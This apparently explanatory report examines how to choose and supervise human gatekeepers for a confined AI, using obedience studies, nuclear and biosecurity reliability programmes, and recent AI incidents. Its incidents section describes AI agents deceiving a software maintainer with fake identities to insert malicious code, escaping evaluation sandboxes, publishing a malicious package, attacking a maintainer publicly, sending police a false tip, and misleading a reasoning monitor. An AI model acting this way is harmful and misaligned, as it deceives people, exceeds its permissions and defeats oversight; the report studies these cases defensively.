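In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses turned out not to have noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, according to Simply Psychology. A laboratory would need different remedies for these two mistakes. A checklist or a second reader might catch an unnoticed dose, but would do little for a nurse who has read the label and trusts the doctor over it.

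A guard has no duty to obey an AI, which limits the comparison with a doctor. But the nurses who noticed the overdose were relying on the doctor's superior knowledge, and a guard could come to trust an AI in the same way. If the AI's technical judgements had been better than the guard's for months, it would be natural for the guard to assume that it had a good reason for an odd request. A manager who supports the request could also pass it on, and the guard would then be dealing with a real superior.

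The nurses also explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff broke the written rule against telephone orders so often that another breach did not alert them to danger. The same could happen in a laboratory whose guards routinely allow exceptions because the procedure is too slow.

### What changed when most nurses refused

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses and got almost the opposite result, with only two preparing to give the overdose. Simply Psychology lists three changes: the caller used the name of a physician the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them, and they were free to consult colleagues.

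Because all three changed at once, the study can't show which of them mattered. A known doctor's name might even be expected to increase obedience. The familiar drug bears most directly on the choice between lay and expert guards. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew what too much Valium does to a patient. Hofling's nurses were just as much professionals, but their training did not cover Astroten, so they had only a number on a label to go on. An expert gatekeeper may be in the same position as Hofling's nurses whenever an AI asks for something new, which a capable AI is likely to do.

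Later simulations make it doubtful that having colleagues nearby is enough. Simply Psychology describes several studies in which staff or students had to deal with a senior person's mistake.

| Study | People in the study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling, 1966 | 22 nurses | Unknown doctor orders an unfamiliar drug by telephone | 21 began to comply |
| Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | 18 nurses | Known doctor's name, familiar drug, colleagues to consult | 2 prepared to comply |
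| Delaloye and colleagues, 2020 | 48 resuscitation teams | Senior physician gives an incorrect drug order in a simulation | 24 teams followed it |
| Violato and colleagues, 2022 | 59 students | Senior anaesthetist persists with a failing procedure in a simulation | 21 did not directly challenge it |

Participants in the 2020 simulation had colleagues in the room, but half the teams still followed the wrong order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor playing the physician behaved more hierarchically. So a second guard may add little protection if the first is senior and has already made up their mind. In the 2022 study, more than a third of the participants, who were still in training, did not directly challenge the anaesthetist. That is milder than following a wrong order, since the students who kept quiet were not carrying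 out an order themselves.

The difference between the two telephone studies is much larger than anything selection seemed likely to achieve. The odds of complying fell from 21 to 1 in the first to 1 to 8 in the second, a factor of about 170, compared with 2.2 for hiring the top 1% in the earlier model. Both studies were small, so the true factor could be much lower, but it would still be about six if the compliance rates were 77% in the first study and 35% in the second, the least favourable ends of their 95% ranges. The results are also eleven years apart and come from different nurses. Still, a laboratory that wants firm guards should probably look at their working conditions before their personalities. It could remove time pressure, let guards talk to colleagues, and make sure that refusing a request has no bad consequences for them.

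Neither telephone study included a legitimate urgent order. A nurse who refused every telephone instruction would have passed both tests, but might have left a patient without needed medicine. The studies therefore measure something like wrongful release, but not wrongful refusal.

### Asking people whether they would refuse

Asking candidates in an interview what they would do is the easiest test of resistance, and probably the worst. Simply Psychology reports that when Hofling's team described the Astroten call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would not give the drug, including all 21 students.

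If the nurses who took the real calls had answered the questionnaire in the same way, about 94% of them would have promised to refuse, but only about 5% did refuse. Even if every nurse who refused had promised to, only about one promise in twenty would have been kept. The comparison is rough because most of the people who answered the questionnaire were students, the hospitals differed, and the respondents had no caller pressuring them.

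A 2025 study suggests that knowing about this problem doesn't remove it. Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults to predict how they and others would behave in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. The adults expected much less obedience than that, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure made no significant difference to their predictions about themselves, according to Simply Psychology.

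Confidence did not predict which guards would release the AI in the box games either. Some confident guards kept it confined and others let it out, so a laboratory would learn very little by asking candidates how sure they are.

### What a hiring test could measure

This evidence suggests that education and political views are weak signs of resistance to persuasion. Knowledge of the subject of the request looks more useful. The policy professionals changed their views about half as much as the online workers, and nearly all the nurses who knew the drug refused. But both comparisons have other possible explanations, and neither gives a correlation that a laboratory could put into the selection model.

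It might be better to measure resistance directly, by giving candidates misleading advice and counting how often they accept it. The quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes argued for wrong answers gives an idea of how well this could work. The rate at which people accepted those answers had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 24, so real differences between people have a standard deviation of about √(32² − 24²), or 21 points, and account for about 44% of the variance in scores. A score based on the five or so misleading questions each person saw would correlate about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44) with that person's underlying tendency to accept such advice. With twenty misleading questions, the correlation would rise to about 0.87.

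Both figures are far above the 0.3 in the model, but they are correlations with the tendency to accept bad quiz advice, not with weakness as a guard. Some people resisted the bad advice because they knew the answer, and accepting a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from releasing an AI. If the tendency to accept bad quiz advice correlated 0.4 with weakness as a guard, the twenty-question test would correlate only about 0.35 with that weakness, and adding more questions could not raise the correlation above 0.4. The test has to resemble the job, with the kinds of requests a guard will see, including some that the candidate should approve.

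Candidates also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Hofling's nurses did not know, which is much of why the result deserves to be taken seriously, but they had not consented either, and the study left some of them distressed. A laboratory could avoid the worst of these problems by asking guards, when they take the job, to agree to occasional staged requests at unannounced times.

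Such drills would expose a weak guard fairly quickly. Someone who gives way to one attempt in five has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten drills. Showing that a guard is very good takes much longer. To be 95% confident that a guard gives way less than 2% of the time, a laboratory would need about 150 drills without a single failure. Even then, it would have tested the guard only against attempts it knew how to stage.

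## Real cases in which AI systems worked on people with access or authority

Drills can only include attempts that a laboratory has thought of. Outside the laboratory, a few people have already had to respond, without preparation, to AI systems that moved them emotionally or pressured them. None of them was guarding a confined AI, but each had some access or influence that an AI might exploit.

### An engineer who took a chatbot's side

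In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, a conversational language model that the public could not yet use, produced hateful or discriminatory language. After long conversations with it about its feelings and rights, he concluded that it was sentient. Senior managers looked into his claim and rejected it. He brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA. In June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he published an edited transcript of the conversations. The company dismissed him the following month.

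Nothing suggests that Lemoine could have released LaMDA by himself, but he did share what it had written, against his employer's rules. This did little damage because the text was a conversation about feelings. Code might have done more harm if someone had run it on another computer.

Lemoine's expertise suited the job Google gave him, which was to check a model's answers for prejudice. It didn't help him much in judging whether the model was sentient, because no accepted test for sentience existed, and he said himself that his belief was religious and not scientific. Hofling's nurses were similarly trained for their work but unfamiliar with the drug they were told to give.

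Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This looks like a case where a few people give way and the rest never would, and in such cases frequently drawing new guards adds to the risk. But others may have had similar thoughts and kept quiet, and there is no evidence that LaMDA was carrying out a plan to win anyone over.

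Because the decision was not Lemoine's alone, Google's managers could reject his conclusion that the company's AI had feelings. That protected Google from one employee's mistake, but it would also have let Google ignore an employee who was right, and a company is not a neutral judge of whether its own product has feelings.

### Users who wanted a model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

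These users had no access to OpenAI's systems. Their power came from their subscriptions and the publicity they could create, and in 2025 that was enough to make the people who controlled the model reverse a decision. An AI may therefore not need to persuade its gatekeeper if enough outsiders support its goal and the gatekeeper's employer listens to them. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to recruit supporters, and users could have become attached to it even if it didn't.

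OpenAI may have been right to give way in 2025. The model had been public for over a year, some people relied on it for their work, and OpenAI had withdrawn it almost without warning. By 2026 the company had given notice and said that very few users still chose the model. Refusing was therefore easier, so the different outcomes don't show that OpenAI had become firmer.

A confined AI would talk to far fewer people, but its work could still win it supporters. If it had designed a successful drug, patients might demand that the laboratory give it more freedom. A lottery among the public would sometimes pick one of those supporters as a guard, which weakens the argument that randomly chosen guards have no stake in the system.

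### The student who warned a maintainer

In a July 2026 case, a human software maintainer had a role closer to a gatekeeper's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for the code's approval. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that the maintainer had caught and rejected the code.

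A maintainer looks after a software project and decides which changes from outsiders to accept. This project, myNetwork, was a program for scanning computer networks that anyone could download from the code-sharing site GitHub. Accepting the change could have put the harmful code on the computers of people who trusted the project. Like a gatekeeper, the maintainer was deciding whether to pass on an AI's output, but did not know that an AI had produced it.

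Reuters (2026) later identified another person who played a large part in the refusal. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve after more than 20 companies rejected him for internships. He had no authority over myNetwork, but he noticed the hidden code and posted a public warning. What looked like two other users insisted that he was wrong, and he told Reuters that their arguments made him "second-guess" himself.

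According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate it. Both steps confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The check carried some risk. Socket, a software security company, reports in *UK Cyber Test* that running the code briefly gave the agent control inside the isolated environment, although the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords.

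The maintainer eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons". Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they had doubts before the warning or were about to accept the code. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters' account suggests that Demir deserves much of the credit.

Demir could run the code, which gave him evidence that his opponent did not control, so he did not have to judge who argued better. Guards in the box games cannot get such evidence. He also had time to run the code, and he could disagree in public without anyone's permission. He thought he was arguing with a human hacker, so a warning about persuasive AI played no part.

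He was neither a lay gatekeeper nor a selected expert. He could read code, which most people chosen by lottery could not, but he held no post and had no professional record in security. The companies that rejected him were not hiring guards, so their decisions don't reliably show how he would have done in a selection process for guards. His case suggests that a guard needs an understanding of the particular request more than seniority. It is weaker evidence about character, because he chose to inspect the project himself, and people who do that are probably unusually careful.

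Waiting for the agent to give up would not have been safe, so a gatekeeper facing such a system needs the power to end the conversation. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the agent kept pressing the maintainers until it used up its computing allowance and the run ended. Anthropic later replayed the run from points in its middle and late stages, without a real internet connection. The model stopped on its own in only 2% of the replays, or 5% when researchers made it clearer that the developers were real.

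Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second person became involved in this case only by luck. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

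### Other reported cases, and those nobody hears about

According to *The First Grievance* on thesythesis.ai, in February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and said it would make one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change within forty minutes because of a project policy. The agent then published a personal attack accusing him of discrimination.

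A clear policy let Shambaugh refuse without first winning an argument. If the claimed speed was real, though, this could have been a wrongful refusal that denied users a useful improvement. The box games don't include pressure like the attack that followed. A gatekeeper who expects public abuse after every refusal might start approving doubtful requests to avoid it. A laboratory could guard against this by keeping gatekeepers' names private.

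Bansal's *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials* describes an agent that used a Fedora developer's account to manipulate a maintainer into accepting a questionable change to the installer of a Linux operating system. This report comes from a reposted blog summary, so it is much weaker evidence than the AISI case. If it is accurate, the maintainer had reason to trust the request because it came from a colleague's account. Resistance to argument would help little there, but a rule requiring the maintainer to confirm unusual requests directly with the colleague might help.

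In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police had real authority, but it isn't clear whether any officer believed the tip or acted on it.

All these cases became public because somebody noticed them and thought them worth reporting. Routine refusals go unreported, as they do in the box games, but so do successful deceptions that nobody discovers. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the cases can't show how often people yield or whether lay people yield more often than experts.

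The myNetwork refusal is especially easy to overrate. Even a maintainer who gave way to 95% of such attempts would refuse one in twenty, and this could have been one of those refusals. The case does show that a current AI system can deceive and pressure a real person to get harmful code approved, without anyone telling it to.

AISI's search was more systematic because it covered all 122 runs of its test, not only those that had caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations. That rate describes the model's behaviour under AISI's unusual conditions. An equivalent rate for people would require a record of everyone such agents approached and what each person did.

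### Breaches that needed nobody's consent

The largest incidents of July 2026 happened without an AI persuading a guard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection, then broke into Hugging Face through other technical flaws, without needing approval from an employee of either company.

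Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic also blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, but it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Record reports that AISI has pointed out that neither company's incidents involved deception aimed at people.

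Choosing a firmer gatekeeper would not have prevented these breaches. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI does not have a person review each package before publication. The change to myNetwork needed a person's approval and never got it. A human gatekeeper can only help where the AI has to ask for permission, though two incidents are too few for a fair comparison.

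In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of that incident. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and resumed the evaluations, and the agents were soon back online. Someone with the authority to delay the restart might have done so if they had known about the May incident. Nobody was trying to persuade these people, so more resistance to persuasion would have made no difference.

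AISI made a different mistake. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable. Specialists granted this access routinely, and a gatekeeper with less knowledge might simply have accepted the practice, so the better safeguard is probably to make someone justify the access again for each new model. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) concludes that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

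Experts can also be too quick to believe what an AI writes about itself. When Anthropic first reported its incidents in July, it said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic decided that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have based such strong claims on it. The breaches were over by then, but a gatekeeper who made the same mistake during a test might let the test continue.

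Replacing the human reviewer with software does not remove this weakness. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on its main incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen worked reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

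## How nuclear and biological sites select and supervise trusted staff

For nuclear weapons, the United States relies on personnel reliability programmes, which screen people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. The Defense Department runs one for the armed forces, and the Energy Department runs another for the sites that build and maintain the weapons. Both choose people individually and use chance only to decide when to test some of them. A laboratory that wanted reliable gatekeepers would probably start by copying these programmes.

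### Which jobs need certification

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, divides the jobs it covers into two classes. People in "critical" positions either have access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, or handle launch codes and orders. Bomber pilots and missile crews hold critical positions. People in "controlled" positions either have access without that knowledge, as crane operators do, or guard the weapons. Clerks and cooks in the same unit don't need certification as long as they have no access.

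Critical positions require a higher security clearance because the department is concerned that people with technical knowledge could tamper with a weapon without normal monitoring detecting it. In an AI laboratory, the same kind of knowledge is a reason to choose someone as a gatekeeper. But an engineer who can see what a new network connection would allow could also open one and hide it from colleagues. On the nuclear model, expert gatekeepers would therefore face stricter screening than lay ones. Lay gatekeepers could still do more harm than a crane operator, who can lift a warhead but not arm it, because approving an AI's release may take no technical skill.

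*Human Reliability Program*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the Energy Department's rules for people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most tightly protected quantities of weapons-usable material, or know the weak points in the security of nuclear transports. Managers can nominate other jobs for certification, but they must first examine whether physical or administrative controls would make it unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. The Defense Department also keeps certified positions to a minimum and reviews the list every year. An AI laboratory could likewise try to redesign a job so that nobody has dangerous access alone before looking for someone trustworthy enough to have that access.

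### Screening

In the armed forces, a certifying official decides whether to accept each candidate. The official starts with a background investigation, a medical review of the candidate's health records, the personnel file and an interview. Candidates also take drug tests and must show they can learn the job. The Department of Defense wants people who are dependable, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, with "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The official makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment" rather than applying a pass mark, and has to know the staff well enough to keep judging them.

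The Energy Department relies more on doctors and psychologists, and its certificates last for only a year.

| | Defense Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Security investigation, repeated every five years | "Q" clearance, with the security file reviewed every year |
| Health | Review of health records, with a mental health consultation when indicated | Medical assessment and psychological interview every year, psychological test every third year |
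| Drugs and alcohol | Drug tests for everyone certified | Random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year |
| Polygraph | Random examinations for designated command-and-control posts | Possible for designated posts, as part of a counterintelligence evaluation |
| Length of certification | As long as the person holds the job and meets the standards | 12 months |

Neither the nuclear nor the biological scheme tests how easily someone can be persuaded. The Code of Federal Regulations defines reliability as the ability "to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations", which suits a weapons store, where written procedures cover nearly everything. Someone guarding a confined AI also has to judge requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

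Some of the warning signs could count against a good gatekeeper. Energy Department supervisors have to report staff who fail to comply with work directives or show hostility towards authority. That is usually sensible, but Hofling's nurses went wrong by obeying a superior, and reporting such staff might get some of the people most willing to refuse a bad order removed.

### Observation, reporting and removal

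The Department of Defense considers certified staff's behaviour on and off duty, and requires them to let officials see their police, credit and mental health records. If someone hasn't been observed for a while, the certifying official must check on that period, for instance with another interview or credit check. At Energy Department sites, certified staff who have been off sick for five days in a row must see a site doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties. Staff who don't turn up for a random drug test within two hours of notice count as having refused it.

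Both departments also require certified people to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. People who report themselves risk their jobs, so the rules try to limit the harm to them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, temporary removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay. In the armed forces, a victim of sexual assault can step back from nuclear duties without the certifying official learning why. AI gatekeepers would need similar protection if a laboratory wanted them to admit that a conversation with the AI had shaken them.

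An Energy Department supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately remove that person from the work and bar them from the material, even with an escort. If a senior manager then revokes the certification, the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, but must show either that the decision was clearly erroneous or that there are extraordinary circumstances. The judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. In the Defense Department, a suspension can last up to a year, and a higher official reviews every permanent removal. People can regain their certification if the original problem no longer exists.

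Sites that follow these rules accept that they will remove some innocent people from their posts to avoid keeping a dangerous one. A cautious gatekeeper makes the same trade-off by accepting wrongful refusals to release the AI to avoid a wrongful release. The policy is least disruptive where removed staff are easy to replace.

Each part of the armed forces that runs the programme must report its removals every year under nine reasons, such as debt, crime, drug misuse and security violations. None of the nine is that someone won the person over. Neither the manual nor the Energy Department's regulation gives totals. Totals would help to show how much the schemes add after the first screening, but not how many disasters the removals prevented, since hardly anyone can know what a removed person would have done.

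The Energy Department's reliability programme may not be permanent. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would make many of its regulations expire unless it renews them. Most would expire after one year, but those for the reliability programme would last five because the programme protects staff, facilities and nuclear material. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections. In August, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* was still listed.

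### The two-person rule

Nuclear sites supplement screening with the two-person rule, under which nobody may perform a critical act alone or be alone with a weapon or the material for one. Each of the two must also know enough to recognise a wrong act by the other, because a companion who cannot tell a repair from sabotage adds very little protection.

The Department of Defense applies the same idea to visitors and other uncertified people, who do not count as having access while under escort, provided the certified escort could detect an unauthorised action. The department sometimes lets people start work before their background investigation is complete, but it forbids pairing two of them.

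In an AI laboratory, the two-person rule would require a second person who could recognize an improper change, not just provide a second signature. An expert and a member of the public can usefully share a decision about release, since either can refuse. But they could not satisfy the rule when the expert changes the AI's network settings, because the layperson could not tell whether the expert had opened one connection or two. A laboratory might need two experts to make such a change, even if a layperson also voted on whether to allow it.

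The two-person rule can also fail when both people are competent. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear managers from cases in which trusted staff did serious harm. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves stole £26 million by taking both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part in the plot, but he was acquitted. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. In one database of crimes at guarded sites, about a tenth involved more than one insider.

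The two-person rule depends on the two people failing independently. A kidnapper who wants to coerce both guards has to reach both families, whereas an AI that talks to both guards can try to persuade them in the same conversation. The rule would catch only a guard who acted without the other's agreement. If the AI convinced both, each would check that the other carried out every step of the release correctly.

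Adding guards also adds insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This is a reason not to give each guard in a large rotating pool lasting access to the system. A laboratory could reduce the risk by ending each guard's access when their shift ends.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Background checks describe a person's past, and some people change after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. Continued monitoring should catch such changes, but it can miss them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow.

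Obvious warning signs are no use if the people who see them have reasons to keep quiet. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, told colleagues and superiors for years that he approved of suicide bombing. In 2009 he shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Bunn and Sagan found that all his formal evaluations had been positive. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, the army needed psychiatrists, and Hasan's superiors at his previous post knew that he would soon move and no longer be their responsibility.

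Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and talked to fellow workers about holy war. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. Such a rule works only if colleagues are willing to cause trouble for one another, and gatekeepers in a small team who depend on each other every day may be reluctant to do so. Blake Lemoine himself told Google that he believed LaMDA had feelings, but a gatekeeper who planned to act on such a belief might tell nobody.

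Guards can also stop responding to alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters set off several alarms as they got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the wall of a building full of bomb-grade uranium. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of looking. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was construction work. A gatekeeper who receives hundreds of warnings a day about harmless requests could easily start ignoring them too.

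### Exams and drills that measured nothing

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exams. Dozens of officers had shared answers or known about the cheating. These officers had been through the stricter form of screening, because missile crews hold critical positions. Air Force investigators blamed much of the cheating on commanders who treated anything less than a perfect score as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions.

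The scandal shows that officers whom the programme had certified for their integrity would cheat together when their careers depended on it. The cheating also made their exam results worthless as a measure of competence. The officers did not try to launch anything, and the scandal is no evidence that they were disloyal.

Something similar had happened at Y-12 years before the nun arrived, when the company that supplied the plant's guards learned the details of mock attacks up to three weeks ahead, put its best people on duty for them and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Several participants said defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded when they were hit. Gatekeepers would face the same temptation if a laboratory tested them with staged requests and paid them by the results. Their managers would benefit from good scores too, so they should not know when a drill is coming either.

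Bunn and Sagan admit that realistic tests are very hard to run at nuclear sites, where a mock attack can get someone killed. A confined AI's gatekeepers are easier to test, because a staged request can look exactly like a real one and an engineer can make sure that approving it does nothing.

### Bruce Ivins

The best-known suspected insider in biology was an expert with a security clearance. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five of them died. The FBI eventually named as its suspect Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases.

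Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Some of Ivins's former colleagues never accepted that he had sent the letters. If the FBI was wrong, the case shows how hard it can be to identify an insider even after years of investigation.

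Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Ivins, but they doubt he meant to kill anyone. They believe his main motive was to renew public interest in the threat of anthrax. An attack would also make his vaccine work more important and raise his patent income. In their view, he was a sick man with terrible judgement who may have thought he was serving his country.

That would make him a closer parallel to a persuaded gatekeeper than a spy is. A spy usually knows that their employer would see the act as a betrayal. Someone who believes that the public needs to be warned, or that a confined AI could end a disease, may feel that their employer would approve if it understood why they acted.

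### Why rare failures defeat screening

The National Research Council's 2003 report on the polygraph gives a standard example of testing for something rare. In this example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is set to catch eight of them. It would also flag about 16% of the innocent employees.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees | About 1,600 | About 8,390 |

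Only about one flagged person in 200 is a spy. The test is still useful, because an employee's chance of being a spy was one in 1,000 before it and is about one in 4,200 after passing. But the organisation has to investigate about 1,600 innocent people to find eight spies, and two more spies pass and stay in their jobs. A stricter standard for flagging people would spare nearly all the innocent but let most of the spies through.

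A second test of the same quality would not solve the problem. Even if its errors were independent of the first test's, it would still leave about 260 suspects, of whom only six or seven would be spies. In practice the errors would overlap, since an innocent person who is nervous during one test is likely to be nervous during the other.

The same arithmetic applies to warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had worried their supervisors or colleagues beforehand. That figure alone doesn't show how well such worries predict sabotage, because it leaves out the harmless employees who also worry their colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in ten does so and one in 10,000 is a saboteur. Then only about one in 1,000 of the employees who worry their colleagues is a saboteur, and a manager who assumes that such an employee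 is harmless will nearly always be right.

Screening tests are also hard to improve because there are too few real spies to learn reliably which answers or habits give them away. After ten years without a theft, managers cannot tell whether the screening worked or nobody was going to steal anything.

False alarms do less harm when a laboratory is hiring a few gatekeepers than when it is screening staff it has already trained. The laboratory will turn away most applicants anyway, but removing 16% of a trained workforce would do it severe harm.

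Weakness under persuasion may also be much more common than treachery, which would make it easier to screen for. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 candidates would give in to a certain kind of argument, and a test could detect them as well as the imaginary polygraph detects spies. It would flag 1,600 of them and 1,280 candidates who would not give in, so more than half of its flags would be correct. Among those who passed, under 6% would give in, compared with 20% of all candidates. If the AI were persuasive enough to sway 95% of candidates, about 82% of those who passed would still give in. Screening therefore helps most when the weakness is neither very rare nor nearly universal, but nobody has yet built a test this accurate for persuasion.

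### Why biology did without a national programme

After the FBI named Ivins, American officials considered whether everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens should go through a reliability programme like those at nuclear sites. These scientists already had to pass a federal security check before handling the pathogens. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on the misuse of biology, recommended against such a programme. It found too little evidence that one would stop an insider to justify the burden on laboratories, and it feared that the intrusion would drive good researchers out of the field. It preferred to strengthen local supervision and encourage scientists to take responsibility for one another's conduct.

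The board did not claim that insiders were harmless, and its alternative has a weakness, since Hasan's and Mobley's colleagues also had every chance to speak up. But the board's worry about recruitment applies to AI companies. Soldiers expect checks on their private lives, while an AI researcher who dislikes them can often find another job within weeks. The burden would be far lighter if a laboratory imposed such checks only on its few gatekeepers.

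### Staff with access to advanced AI

AI companies have concentrated on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND advised companies to keep the weights on a small number of well-guarded systems, give fewer people access to them and set up programmes against insider threats.

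Anthropic adopted part of the nuclear approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. It said that two people would have to authorise access to the model's weights, and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Its policy at the time did not require these rules to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who set out to betray the company.

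These controls deal with theft, but a gatekeeper can do great harm without stealing anything. An engineer can give an agent an internet connection, or pass on a piece of its code, without touching the weights. The internet access that AISI gave its agents was enough for the attempt on myNetwork. A laboratory that took the nuclear model seriously would extend its two-person control to such permissions, and would have to make sure that the second person understood them.

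### A guard who is loyal, stable and convinced

Reliability programmes guard against people who are disloyal, unstable or open to coercion. A laboratory would want to keep such people away from a confined AI, since an outsider, or perhaps the AI itself, could bribe a gatekeeper who is heavily in debt. But a loyal, mentally well gatekeeper with no debts might still come to believe, after weeks of conversation with the AI, that it is safe and that people are dying because it is confined.

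The usual checks would find little wrong with such a person. The background investigation and drug test would come back clean, and the psychologist at the yearly interview would meet someone calm and thoughtful. The duty to self-report would not help, because the gatekeeper would see nothing to report. Bunn and Sagan warn that screening for loyalty misses people who do harm in pursuit of "a distorted vision of the public good". One of their examples is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the computers of a Lithuanian nuclear plant to show that its security needed improving.

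Limits on what staff can do would transfer better to guarding a confined AI than vetting would. If releasing the AI required a second person's agreement, a gatekeeper persuaded to release it still could not do so alone.

Energy Department staff must tell a doctor about any condition that needs medication, whether or not they feel impaired. A laboratory could also adopt a similar rule, requiring gatekeepers to tell a supervisor as soon as they begin to find the AI's case for more freedom convincing, whether or not they think the case is sound. They would hand over the request and move to other work on full pay, with no suggestion that they had failed. Someone new would then examine the argument in writing, since it might be right.

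## Guardians drawn by lot or brought in from outside

Nuclear sites choose and supervise their own guards. An AI laboratory that did the same could favour gatekeepers who rarely refuse anything, or put pressure on those who do. Some institutions prevent this by drawing the guardian by lot, and others by bringing in outsiders. Nearly all of them add further safeguards, which makes it hard to tell how much a lottery achieves on its own.

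### What surrounds the draw in a jury

In England, a computer picks potential jurors at random from the electoral register. The prosecutor and the defendant have no say in the draw, and they can't know months ahead whom to bribe or threaten. The same is true of a gatekeeper drawn at the last moment.

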